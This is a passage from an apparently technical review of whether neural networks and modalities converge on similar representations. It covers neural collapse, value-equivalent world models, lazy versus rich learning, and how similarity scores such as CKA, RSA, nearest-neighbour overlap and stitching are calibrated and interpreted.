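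Suppose each of the three classes contains two equally common kinds, such as terriers and greyhounds among the dogs, and a third activation is 0.2 for one kind and −0.2 for the other. This difference accounts for about 4% of the variance between activation vectors. If training shrinks all differences within classes by a factor of 100, this share falls to about 0.0004%. A linear probe that uses the sign of the third activation can still tell the two kinds apart perfectly, as long as any noise has shrunk as well. Collapse makes the difference far less prominent, but it removes the information only if the difference reaches zero or sinks below the noise.

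### What survives the collapse

In at least one well-studied case, a network kept information that its training labels left out. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, into five arbitrary pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs. They trained a network on the five labels until its last-layer representations collapsed into five clusters. Even after 1,000 passes through the data, each cluster still contained two smaller ones that matched the original classes. A clustering method recovered this split without the original labels. A linear classifier trained on the recovered labels reached 93% accuracy on the ten original classes, close to that of a network trained on all ten labels.

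The labels therefore determined which differences were prominent, while weaker differences still followed the structure of the images. The order in which the clusters formed also suggests that both the labels and the images had an influence. Ten clusters matching the original classes formed first, and the five matching the labels formed later. When Yang and colleagues instead split each class at random to make 20 labels, ten clusters again formed first, followed by 20.

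*Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) found the same order in small transformers trained on artificial languages. In one language, every input described one of two colours and one of four shapes, and each of the eight combinations had its own label. The labels did not indicate that a red circle has more in common with a red square than with a blue star, but early in training, inputs that shared an attribute had more similar representations. This pattern later weakened, and the last layer moved towards an arrangement in which all labels are equally far apart. The shared attributes could remain visible in earlier layers.

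The move towards label-only geometry was stronger in larger models. This complicates Huh and colleagues' argument from capacity, because a larger model that comes closer to the optimum of a narrow task may become more task-relative. However, the networks were trained on only 800 examples for up to 10,000 passes, which is very unlike how language models are trained.

Language models don't collapse in this way. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists noise-free labels and training towards zero loss among the conditions under which collapse is expected. Ordinary text often breaks the first condition, because a passage can continue in several ways. Abrahao examined 14 language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, treating each possible next token (a word or part of a word) as a class. Full collapse would give all passages followed by the same token the same representation. But differences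 between such passages accounted for 79–91% of the variance in 13 of the models, and for 69% in the other.

Abrahao argues that the objective requires some of this spread. Grammar may make a verb almost certain to come next, but which verb depends on the context, so the activations have to carry information about the context. For categories that contain two tokens, he proves that the spread has a minimum proportional to how much the context reveals about which token comes next. In a test on four models, the distances between the average activations for different tokens in a category tended to increase with this information, but the total variance showed no consistent relation to it. The theory explains why language models cannot collapse completely, but the test leaves most of the variance unexplained.

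### World models that are right only about value

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards. Some agents plan with an internal model that predicts the results of their actions. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) show in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that such a model can be wrong about many things without making the agent's decisions any worse.

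The value of a state is the total reward that the agent can expect from there, with later rewards counting for less. It depends on the agent's *policy*, which is its rule for choosing actions. To plan, the agent repeatedly updates an estimate v of each state's value:

new v(s) = expected value of [reward + γ · v(next state)],

where γ is a number below 1 that discounts the future. The agent's predictions affect the plan only through this expected value. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions v if they give the same updates for all of them.

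Suppose that pressing a button takes a robot to the left room or the right room with equal probability, and never to the middle room. The rooms have values of 0 (left), 5 (middle) and 10 (right), so pressing the button is worth 5 on average. A model that always predicts the middle room also gives a value of 5, even though its prediction is always wrong. Any model that gives the left and right rooms the same probability q, and the middle room 1 − 2q, gives the correct value too.

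In another task, the middle room is worth 1 and the other two are worth 0. The correct average is 0, and only q = 0.5 produces it. With both tasks, the true model is the only acceptable one.

Grimm and colleagues prove a general version of this. With S states and A actions, m independent policies and k independent functions leave a set of acceptable models with at most S(SA − mk) dimensions. With 20 states, 5 actions and policies that together cover every action, 10 functions leave up to 1,000 dimensions, 19 leave up to 100, and 20 leave only the true model. Adding a function that is a weighted sum of the others rules out no more models.

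Value equivalence is therefore compatible with the many-tasks argument, since with enough different tasks, only an accurate model is value equivalent for all of them. The number of different tasks a real system has to serve is still in dispute.

The tasks also have to differ in their rewards, not only in the policies being evaluated. In a follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) consider models that must give the correct value of every possible policy, but only for one fixed reward. Many different models meet this requirement. If the reward never depends on the background of an image, then no policy's value does either, and the model can predict anything about the background. Planning with any of these models still leads to optimal behaviour, so an agent does not need to represent parts of its environment that never affect its reward.

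The 2020 experiments also suggest that an agent that can represent only part of its environment does best to represent the part that affects its reward. Grimm and colleagues limited the capacity of the agents' models and compared training them for value equivalence with training them to predict the next state. On simple tasks such as catching a falling object and balancing a pole, the value-equivalent models generally led to better decisions, and their advantage tended to be greatest when capacity was most limited.

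### One task, two kinds of code

Two networks with the same design, data and objective can learn different features if their initial weights differ in size. In *lazy* learning, the weights start large and those leading into the hidden layer barely change, so nearly all the learning happens in the output weights. In *rich* learning, the weights start small and training changes the hidden layer to suit the task.

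Training has to change small initial weights proportionally more than large ones, as a network with two weights and output a·b·x shows. Suppose training has to raise the product a·b by 1. If both weights start at 10, each needs to rise by only 0.5% to take the product from 100 to 101. If both start at 0.1, each must become about ten times as large. In a network with many hidden units, large random weights produce a random mixture of the inputs that training hardly changes. Small weights have to grow, and they grow mainly in directions that reduce the error.

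Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022), in *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, demonstrated the effect on a task with two contexts. The network saw an image of a blob and had to judge its horizontal position in one context and its vertical position in the other. The results at the two extremes were:

| | Rich learning | Lazy learning |
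|---|---|---|
| Scale of initial weights | 0.01 | 3.0 |
| Position encoded in the hidden layer | Mainly the relevant one | Both, in both contexts |
| Dimensions that explain 95% of the variance | 6 | 9 |
| Dimensions needed for full accuracy | 3 | 8 |

Lazy networks learned up to ten times faster, but rich networks were more robust to noisy inputs. Someone inspecting the hidden layer of a rich network could see which position mattered in each context, but in a lazy network that had learned the same task, they would see mostly the structure of the images.

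*From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) derives exact equations for learning in two-layer linear networks. It shows that the features a network learns depend on the relative size of the weights in the two layers and on the architecture, as well as on overall weight size. So the objective alone doesn't determine the features, even when a network achieves it perfectly. *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus* reports a related result for networks trained to predict what a mouse would sense next on a task. Several types of network predicted accurately without developing the code found in mouse brains, because accurate prediction constrained only the directions that the output step read.

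### Brains and animals

Flesch and colleagues looked for the same two kinds of code in people. They trained 32 volunteers to judge pictures of trees by leafiness in one context and by number of branches in the other, then scanned their brains during the task. In three regions towards the front and top of the brain, activity matched the rich networks, with the irrelevant property suppressed. Early visual cortex, which handles the first stages of sight, mainly reflected the number of branches. A classifier trained on activity in early visual cortex to read a property when it was relevant could also read it when it was irrelevant, but classifiers trained on the other three regions could not do this reliably.

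Brain scans cannot resolve single neurons, so the researchers also reanalysed neural recordings from two macaques. They found strong support for the rich pattern in one animal, while the other's neurons mostly encoded a single property. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* (2022), a review, concludes that neural recordings support the existence of both kinds of code. The human results suggest that one brain may contain both, with the more task-relative features further from sensory input. Zhao and her coauthors saw a similar gradient in their transformers, where the labels generally had the most influence near the output.

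Biologists proposed that perception depends on an animal's needs long before anyone could test the idea on a neural network. In the early twentieth century, Jakob von Uexküll argued that each species lives in its own *Umwelt*, a world consisting only of what the animal can sense and act on. His best-known example is the tick, which waits on a plant until it smells butyric acid from a mammal's skin, then drops and uses warmth to find a place to feed. The mammal's colour and species are not part of the tick's world. In statistical terms, a few signals are close to sufficient for everything the tick has to do.

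The psychologist James Gibson later developed a version of the idea that fits less neatly on one side of the debate. In *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979), he argued that animals perceive *affordances*, the opportunities for action that their surroundings offer. A pond's surface affords walking to a water strider but not to a dog. The affordance depends on the animal, but it is also a physical fact about the water, and another light insect with similar legs could use it too.

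## How to measure whether two models represent things alike

Testing these predictions requires a measure of *representational similarity*, which is how alike two models' representations of the same inputs are. Researchers can't compare activations one by one, because the third activation in one model has no particular connection with the third in another, and the models may differ in width (the number of activations in a layer). Most measures instead compare how the two models arrange a set of inputs. A comparison has six steps:

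1. Choose a set of inputs and run them through both models.
2. Choose which layers to compare.
3. Choose a score.
4. Work out what the score would be by chance.
5. Compute the same score with an untrained network, and for two good models of the same kind, to see how low and how high it goes in practice.
6. Report the score with these reference values and the choices behind it.

The inputs limit what the comparison can detect. If every image shows a striped object, the comparison cannot reveal a difference in how two models represent texture. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues more generally that a score from finitely many inputs shows similarity only on those inputs, unless they are varied enough to determine how the networks respond across the whole task. To compare a vision model with a language model, researchers use images paired with captions.

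A researcher can choose the layers in advance, for example the middle layer of each model, or compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. The second method finds similarity wherever it occurs, but it is also more likely to produce a high score by chance because it makes more comparisons.

### Four scores

Let X be a table with one row for each of n inputs and one column for each activation in the first model. Let Y be the same for the second model, with the inputs in the same order, and subtract the mean from every column. *Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) is then

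CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The same number results from listing the inner product of every pair of inputs in each model and taking the cosine between the two lists. CKA runs from 0 to 1 and ignores rotations, reflections and changes of overall scale. It does not ignore a change that stretches some directions more than others, and high-variance directions dominate it.

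*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA) to address a flaw in some earlier scores, which treated two representations as identical if any invertible linear map turned one into the other. When a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, such a map can generally move the inputs' vectors to any other arrangement, so those scores can't distinguish between representations. The paper compared ten networks of the same design, trained from different initial weights, and checked whether each layer's best match in another network was the corresponding layer. It was 99.3% of the time with CKA, compared with 15.1% for the best score based on canonical correlations, the older approach.

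*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) comes from neuroscience. It measures the dissimilarity of every pair of inputs in each model, for example by the distance between their vectors, and then computes

RSA = rank correlation between the two lists of n(n − 1)/2 dissimilarities.

RSA ignores any change that keeps the dissimilarities in the same order, such as squaring every distance. Training can produce such changes. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Plato to Aristotle* that, in an idealised setting, two contrastive learners with different losses converge on the same order of distances but not the same distances. RSA would then reach 1, while CKA would stay below 1.

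The *mutual nearest-neighbour score*, which Huh and colleagues used for most of their evidence, looks only at which inputs lie close together. If N_X(i) and N_Y(i) are the sets of the k inputs closest to input i in the two models, then

neighbour score = average over all i of |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k.

It ignores how far away the neighbours are and how the more distant inputs are arranged.

*Stitching* feeds the early layers of model A into the late layers of model B through a simple trained map s, usually a linear one, while the weights of both models stay fixed. As Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, define it,

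stitching penalty = lowest loss of B_late(s(A_early(x))) over all allowed maps s − loss of B.

The penalty can be in units such as percentage points of accuracy, which are easier to interpret than a CKA of 0.8. Stitching ignores any difference that s can undo and anything that B's late layers do not need. For example, adding 1,000 random activations to A would lower its CKA with B, but s can discard them. The map s has to be simple, because a powerful one could learn the task itself. Stitching is a *functional* measure, since it depends on the model's outputs, while the other three are *representational*. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) covers many more measures of both kinds.

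The invented network that reports shape shows how much the scores can differ. Its hidden layer is (s, 2c, 0.1t), where s is shape, c is colour and t is texture. The table compares it with three other networks on eight inputs, one for each combination of properties, without the noise. The last column shows how accurately the first network's final step reports shape when it receives the other network's hidden layer through a linear map.

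| Second network's hidden layer | CKA | RSA | Neighbour score (k = 3) | Accuracy when stitched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2s, c, 0.1t): shape more prominent than colour | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 100% |
| (s, 2c, 0): no texture | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 100% |
| (0, 2c, 0.1t): no shape | 0.97 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 50% |

A network with no information about shape cannot do the first network's task. It is still more similar to the first network on all three representational scores than the network that encodes all three properties is, because colour accounts for most of the distance between inputs in the first network.

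### Wider models score higher by chance

Two unrelated models usually get a nonzero score. For the neighbour score, each input has k neighbours in each model, drawn from the n − 1 other inputs. If the models are unrelated, on average a share k/(n − 1) of an input's neighbours in one model will also be its neighbours in the other. With 1,024 inputs and k = 10, this is 10/1,023, or about 0.0098, however wide the models are.

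*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić) shows that the CKA score expected by chance rises with model width. In a finite sample, every activation in one model covaries slightly with every activation in the other by chance. CKA adds up the squares of these covariances, so they cannot cancel out, and wider models have more of them. For models of width d compared on n inputs, the chance level grows roughly as d/n.

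Shi and colleagues give an exact formula for the average CKA after randomly re-pairing the inputs:

chance level = √(P_X · P_Y) / (n − 1).

Here P is a representation's effective dimension. It equals the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances along each principal direction. Ten equally variable directions give P = 10, but the three activations of the invented network give about 1.5, because colour accounts for most of their variance. A wide layer can therefore have a low chance level if most of its variance lies in a few directions.

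The chance level is highest, at about d/(n + d), when all d activations are independent and equally variable. The next table shows this level for 1,024 inputs. Its third column is for two partly related models whose CKA would be 0.25 with unlimited inputs.

| Width of both models | CKA of unrelated models | CKA of partly related models | Neighbour score of unrelated models (k = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
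| 256 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.0098 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.0098 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.0098 |

The partly related models seem to become more alike as they get wider, although the relationship between them stays the same. Gröger and colleagues prove that, in a setting like this one with a fixed number of inputs, CKA approaches 1 as width increases, even if its true value is low. In their simulations, RSA's chance level stayed near zero at every width.

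Kornblith and colleagues reported that the CKA between separately trained networks approached 1 as their layers got wider. Wider networks may learn more similar representations, but part of the increase could come from a rise in the CKA expected by chance.

### Deeper models offer more chances to match

Two models with L_A and L_B layers have M = L_A × L_B layer pairs. If a researcher reports only the best pair, the score rises with M even when the models are unrelated. Gröger and colleagues prove the bound

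expected best score ≤ μ + Cσ√(log M),

where μ is the chance level for a single pair, σ measures how much chance scores vary, and C is a constant. Squaring the number of pairs, from 100 to 10,000, therefore raises the largest possible excess by a factor of only √2.

With 1,024 inputs and k = 10, the neighbour score has a standard deviation (σ) of about 0.001, and a single unrelated pair of layers scores 0.0098 on average. If layer pairs were independent, the best of 100 unrelated pairs would score about 0.012 on average, and the best of 10,000 about 0.0135. The increase from picking the best pair is smaller in real networks because adjacent layers resemble each other.

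Depth can have a greater effect on CKA, because layers differ in their chance levels and the search for the best score favours pairs with high ones. Suppose every layer in two unrelated models has an effective dimension of 50. The chance level for each pair is 50/1,023, or about 0.05. Adding a layer with an effective dimension of 200 to one model creates pairs with a chance level of √(50 × 200)/1,023, or about 0.10. The best score roughly doubles, although the original layers are unchanged.

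### Calibrating with shuffled inputs

Gröger and colleagues correct both distortions by measuring how high the score gets when any real correspondence between the models has been destroyed. For a single pair of layers, the procedure is:

1. Compute the score with the inputs correctly matched.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, so that each input in the first model is matched with a random input in the second, and compute the score again. Do this 200 times.
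3. Sort all 201 scores and take the 191st as the threshold τ, so that only the top 5% lie above it.
4. Calculate the calibrated score, max((score − τ)/(1 − τ), 0). A score at or below the threshold becomes 0, and a perfect score stays at 1.
5. Calculate a p-value by counting the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the original, adding 1 and dividing by 201.

Shuffling does not change how either model arranges the inputs, so width and effective dimension affect the shuffled scores just as they affect the original score. For the partly related models of width 4,096, the threshold is about 0.80, and the score of 0.85 becomes (0.85 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = 0.25. The two narrower pairs also score about 0.25 after this correction, so the apparent effect of width disappears.

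When the reported score is the best of many layer pairs, the researcher has to calibrate the maximum itself. The researcher applies the same shuffle to every layer of the second model, recomputes the scores for all layer pairs, and keeps the highest. Repeating this 200 times gives a set of maxima from which to take the threshold. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same method and explains that the shuffle must be the same for every layer so that it preserves the relationships between layers within a model while breaking those between models. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the best is not enough, because the result still rose with depth in simulations by Gröger and colleagues.

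If the best neighbour score from 100 layer pairs is 0.10, the threshold is about 0.013 and the calibrated score is about 0.09, so the correction makes little difference. For CKA between wide models, the correction can remove most of the score. The procedure takes about 20 milliseconds per layer pair for CKA on an old graphics card. It assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, so if several inputs are frames from the same video, the shuffles have to preserve that grouping.

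Shi and colleagues also found that calibrating a maximum can reverse a comparison between models, because the threshold for the maximum closely follows the highest chance level of any layer pair, which may not be the pair that matched best. Suppose a small model's best CKA with some reference model is 0.30, and the highest chance level among its layer pairs is 0.05. A larger model's best CKA is 0.35, but one of its other layers raises the highest chance level to 0.20. The calibrated scores are about 0.26 and 0.19, so the larger model appears less similar to the reference. If the researcher had chosen the best-matching layers in advance, and their chance level had been 0.05 for both models, the scores would have been about 0.26 and 0.32.

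Calibration removes most of the apparent convergence between vision and language models on CKA but not on the neighbour score, and Shi and colleagues argue that the method could be responsible for the difference. A careful report should therefore give scores for layers fixed in advance as well as the best match. Another option is debiased CKA, which subtracts the bias analytically so that the chance level averages zero for every layer pair. Gröger and colleagues found that their calibrated scores closely matched the debiased version from *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024).

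Even when the layers are fixed, other choices affect the result. Shi and colleagues measured CKA between vision models and one family of language models, using middle layers. The correlation between CKA and language-model size was 0.70 when they clipped extreme activations before rescaling each vector to length 1, and −1.00 when they skipped the clipping. Readers therefore need to know how a study prepared its activations.

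### An untrained network and a ceiling

Shuffling shows what two models would score if their representations were unrelated, but not how much of their similarity came from training. Even a network with random weights will tend to place two nearly identical photographs close together, because their pixels are nearly identical. Comparing a trained model with an untrained one of the same design gives a baseline that includes this effect.

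Kornblith and colleagues compared networks trained on two different image datasets, using untrained networks as a control. The trained networks' early layers were similar to each other and much less similar to those of untrained networks, so training must have produced most of the resemblance. Bansal and colleagues stitched the early layers of an untrained network to a trained one and found that the combined network performed much worse than the trained one, especially when they stitched at later layers. This also confirmed that their stitching maps were too simple to learn the task themselves.

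Few pairs of models reach a similarity score of 1, so it helps to compare a score with that of two good models of the same kind. These are usually two networks with the same design and training data but different initial weights. When Bansal and colleagues compared such pairs, stitching raised the error rate by at most 3 percentage points, but CKA varied widely and could be as low as 0. A low CKA between two unlike models would mean little if two training runs of the same model scored no higher.

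Shi and colleagues show how this can happen in a linear autoencoder, a simple network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. If training stretches the compressed representation in some direction, the reconstruction step can undo the stretch, so many different representations are equally good. Which one plain gradient descent finds depends on the initial weights. At every finite sample size they tried, none of 48 pairs of runs reached a CKA of 0.99. When they added weight decay, a penalty on large weights, pairs of runs agreed reliably with 4,096 or more training examples. The ceiling should therefore come from models trained the same way as those under study.

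Suppose a vision model and a language model have a neighbour score of 0.10, where chance is 0.01, an untrained network scores 0.03, and two language models of the same kind score 0.50 (all invented figures). The score of 0.10 is ten times chance, but only about 15% of the way from the untrained network's score to that of the two language models. All four numbers must be computed on the same inputs with the same k, because a larger set of inputs can lower the neighbour score, and lowers it more for some pairs of models than for others.

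### What a high score cannot show

Even a perfect score does not show that two models use information in the same way. CKA, RSA and the neighbour score are computed only from the activations, so they do not measure what later layers do with them.

Stitching comes closer, but a stitch that works in one direction can mislead. Suppose model A outputs both the shape and the colour of an object, while model B represents only shape. Stitching A's early layers to B's late layers works because A's early layers contain all the information B's late layers need. The reverse stitch fails because B has no information about colour. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) therefore counts two representations as functionally similar only if stitching works well in both directions. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) also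 rejects one-way tests, and reports that testing both directions gives very different and more intuitive results for models that rely on different information.

Even when stitching works in both directions, it doesn't show which features each model uses. The late layers of a stitched model come from B, so a good result shows that B's late layers can use A's features, but not that A's own late layers do. For example, the two invented networks share a hidden layer, but one outputs shape and the other colour. They still score 1 on CKA, RSA and the neighbour score, and stitching works perfectly in both directions without any map.

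## How far models and modalities converge

Researchers have compared the representations of separately trained networks for more than a decade. Networks that process the same kind of data often have similar representations, even when their training objectives differ. It is less clear how similar the representations of vision and language models are, and whether they grow more alike as the models improve, as the Platonic hypothesis predicts.

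### Early comparisons

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues matched individual neurons between image classifiers that had the same design but different initial weights. Only some features appeared reliably in several networks. The same year, Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching in *Understanding Image Representations by Measuring Their Equivariance and Equivalence*. They joined a network trained to recognise objects to one trained to recognise places, and the combination still performed well. Early layers were more interchangeable than late ones.

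Later work extended these results to other objectives and designs. Bansal and colleagues stitched networks trained without labels to networks trained with labels and found them closely compatible. In *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), Dravid and colleagues found individual neurons in a range of vision models that respond to the same visual patterns.

Merullo and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, fed a vision model's activations into a language model through a single linear map, and the language model could describe the images. This shows that the vision model encodes much of what a caption needs. It doesn't show that the two models arrange images and captions alike, because the map can ignore whatever else the vision model encodes.

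### The measurements behind the Platonic hypothesis

Huh and colleagues tested for convergence on a larger scale, first comparing 78 vision models that differed in design, training objective and data. They grouped the models by how well they performed on a benchmark of varied visual tasks, then used photographs of places to calculate the average neighbour score within each group. The most capable models were the most alike, while weak models differed from one another in many ways.

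This fits the argument that few representations can support many tasks. However, the most capable models may also have been trained with more similar data and objectives, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of that similarity from those of capability.

Huh and colleagues compared vision and language models using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. They gave each image to a vision model and its caption to a language model, then computed the neighbour score with k = 10 for the best-matching pair of layers. The score rose roughly in line with the language model's ability to predict text, and it was also higher for more capable vision models. Language models that were more similar to a vision model did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

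The highest scores were only about 0.16, meaning that an image and its caption shared an average of 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with 0.1 expected by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 was noise or reflected major differences between the models. Koepke and colleagues report in *Back into Plato's Cave* that pairs of vision models score between about 0.5 and 0.7 in a comparable test.

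In the same study, CLIP, a vision model trained to match images with their captions, was more similar to language models than other vision models were. After further training to classify images, it became less similar to them. The narrower training objective seems to have moved CLIP's representation away from the one it shared with language models.

Huh and colleagues also tested their theory of co-occurrence on colours. They built one representation from how often colours appear near each other in photographs and took another from language models. Both arranged the colours roughly as people perceive them. Colour is a favourable case, though, because it has few dimensions and both photographs and text contain a lot of information about it.

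### What survives calibration

Gröger and colleagues repeated the image–text comparison with 204 pairs of models and calibrated the scores by shuffling which caption went with which image. The table gives the correlation between each score and the language model's ability to predict text.

| Score | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
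| Neighbour score, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour score, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Calibration removed much of the trend in CKA, which measures similarity in the overall arrangement of inputs, but barely changed the trend in the neighbour score. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the *Aristotelian* hypothesis that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall arrangement.

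In the re-analysis, all 204 pairs still scored above chance on both kinds of measure, but the growth of global similarity with capability largely disappeared. Landau and Keren cite the re-analysis as a sign that the reported convergence may partly reflect spurious correlations. That is a fair concern about CKA, but it hardly applies to the neighbour score.

The loss of the global trend may be partly an artefact. Width cannot explain the correlation of 0.65 for debiased CKA, so the remaining explanation for its loss is the correction for choosing the best of many layer pairs. Shi and colleagues point out that this correction can distort a comparison. In one family of language models, it changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85, a drop they could predict from the features of individual models, without comparing any two. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the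 middle or end of the model, and prepared the activations as Huh and colleagues had, the trend kept its direction after calibration. Whether the overall arrangement converges therefore remains open.

### Neighbours and distances

Two models can agree on which inputs are close together but not on how close they are. To test for this, Gröger and colleagues used a version of CKA that gives each pair of inputs x and y the weight

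exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²).

A small σ makes the score depend only on pairs of points that lie very close together. At σ = 0.1, most pairs of models scored no higher than chance, and Gröger and colleagues concluded that local distances do not match across models.

This test may be too strict to support that conclusion. On the same images, Koepke and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.80 between an image and its nearest neighbour in DINOv2, a vision model. For vectors of length 1, that is a distance of 0.63. If σ is in the same units, the formula gives such a pair a weight of about two in a billion, so nearly every pair of neighbours would contribute almost nothing to the comparison.

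*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* describes a more direct test. It keeps the neighbours that two models have in common and multiplies each by a weight that depends on how closely the models agree on the distance:

weight = exp(−|log(d₁/d₂)| / τ),

where d₁ and d₂ are the distances in the two models after rescaling, and a smaller τ demands closer agreement. As τ fell from 1 to 0.0001, the scores dropped and the trend with capability flattened.

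The size of the drop depends on how much precision the test requires. If two models differ by 10% on a distance, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1 but less than 0.0001 at τ = 0.01. The result is therefore evidence against near-exact agreement on distances, but models could still agree roughly.

The same paper argues that convergence is not only local. It compares *minimum spanning trees*, which connect all the inputs using links with the smallest possible total length. The share of links that a vision model and a language model had in common rose with capability, even after calibration. However, every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of those the models shared, so comparing trees mostly repeats the neighbour score with k = 1. The models also shared more of the other links than expected by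 chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this number grew with model size.

### Comparisons with up to 15 million images

Koepke and colleagues raised a different objection, that 1,024 images are too few to test for detailed agreement. In a set that small, even an image's nearest neighbours may have little in common with it, because the set contains nothing more similar.

An invented example shows how a small set of photographs can inflate the score. Suppose that a vision model and a language model both place dogs closer to other dogs than to anything else, but the vision model arranges the dogs by pose and the language model by breed, and the two arrangements are unrelated. In a set of 1,000 photographs with 11 dogs, each dog's ten nearest neighbours are the other ten dogs in both models, so its neighbour score is 1. In a set of a million photographs with 10,001 dogs, each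 dog's ten nearest neighbours come from 10,000 other dogs, and the expected score falls to 0.001. If k, the number of neighbours compared, also rises to 10,000, the score returns to 1. With k fixed, the score measures finer distinctions as the set grows, even though the models stay the same.

Koepke and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. They kept the original 1,024 images as queries and added other images and captions from which the models could draw neighbours. With DINOv2 and a language model of 3 billion parameters, the scores were:

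| Neighbours counted | 1,024 images | 15 million images |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| k = 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |

The score stayed stable as the set grew when k was always 1% of the set. When the set grew to a million images, the score between two vision models or two language models fell by at most half, while the score between vision and language models with k = 1 fell by a factor of about 50.

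The drop is unlikely to be due to a poor choice of models or captions. It persisted with larger models, with models from other families, and when the researchers reselected the best layers for each set size. Captions of around 500 words, written by another AI model, raised the scores but did not prevent the drop. In smaller tests, the score between language models and audio or video models fell in the same way.

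An image can have many good captions, and vice versa. When Koepke and colleagues added more captions for each image, or more images for each caption, the neighbour score fell, even after they adjusted it to accept any correct match. A version that counted every item within a fixed distance stayed stable. Koepke and colleagues therefore treat this decline as a limitation of the measure, not as evidence that the models disagree.

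### Whether the surviving agreement is coarse

These results change how one should read the Aristotelian hypothesis. Gröger and colleagues found that local agreement remained after calibration, while global agreement seemed to vanish. Koepke and colleagues argue that both findings reflect the same coarse overlap. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about 1% of the set, and at that scale they find mainly agreement on broad categories. Gröger and colleagues varied the number of neighbours only from 10 to 100, so they did not test neighbourhoods smaller than about 1% of the set.

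The trend with capability also depends on k, the number of nearest neighbors compared. On a million images, better language models were no more similar to DINOv2 than weaker ones when k was 10, but they were more similar when k was 1% of the set. So far, the evidence for growing similarity between vision and language models concerns which broad groups of images belong together.

Shi and colleagues reply that at least part of the collapse comes from the change of scale. As the set grows, the ten nearest neighbours lie closer to the query, so even a small disagreement between two models can push an input out of the ten. They also found that scores stayed nearly stable when the number of neighbours counted grew in proportion to the set. The two groups largely agree on the measurements.

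Pairs of the same kind held up much better under the same change, so scale alone does not explain the difference. A conjecture by Shi and colleagues might explain it. As the set grows without limit, they expect the neighbour score to approach 1 if the two models agree up to a local rescaling of distances, a value between 0 and 1 if the models distort each other's distances smoothly, and 0 if one model separates inputs that the other places arbitrarily close together.

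If the conjecture is right, pairs of vision models behave like the smooth case, while a vision model and a language model may be closer to the last case. For example, two photographs of a town square can be almost identical even though one caption describes the architecture and the other describes a protest. A vision model would place the photographs close together, while a language model would probably separate the captions.

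### Recent language models leave the trend

Huh and colleagues predicted in 2024 that language models would become more similar to vision models as they improved. Koepke and colleagues tested this by comparing 55 language models with the vision model DINOv2, using the 1,024 images from the original study. They fitted a trend line to the language models from that study and checked how well it predicted newer models' similarity to DINOv2.

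On tests of science questions, general knowledge, logic and arithmetic, the line's R² for the newer models ranged from −1.75 to −0.58, which means it predicted worse than guessing their average would have. The newer models' similarity to DINOv2 had levelled off while their test scores kept rising. Leaving out models with further training for instructions or reasoning did not restore the trend.

The line fit better when the researchers measured ability by how well models predicted ordinary text (R² = 0.49) or did on a test of everyday common sense (R² = 0.30). This difference makes sense if similarity depends on how well a model has learned what occurs together in text, as the co-occurrence theory suggests. A model can get better at logic without learning much more about which things appear together in the world.

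The plateau might also be due to the vision models. Koepke and colleagues compared the language models with four sizes of DINOv2 and found the plateau with all four, but they did not test language and vision models that improve together.

### How close the similarity comes to a ceiling

Koepke and colleagues measured the remaining gap between vision and language models using photographs from ImageNet, a dataset sorted into 1,000 categories, paired with long captions. They calibrated the similarity scores between the vision and language models and divided them by the scores between vision models, which served as the ceiling.

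| What the score compares | Vision–language similarity as a share of the vision ceiling |
|---|---|
| Main directions of variation (CKA) | 83–92% |
| Average position of each category (RSA) | About 84% |
| Images within one category (RSA) | 77–85% |
| All pairs of images (RSA) | 51–58% |

The figure for average positions compares a vision–language RSA of 0.79 with the 0.94 of the least similar pair of vision models.

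CKA and RSA differ so much because CKA gives most weight to the directions with the highest variance. Koepke and colleagues kept only the highest-variance directions of each representation and measured RSA as they added more. For one pair of models, RSA peaked at 0.75 with three directions, which accounted for about 30% of each model's variance but 80% of the weight in CKA. With all directions included, RSA fell to 0.55, while CKA hardly changed.

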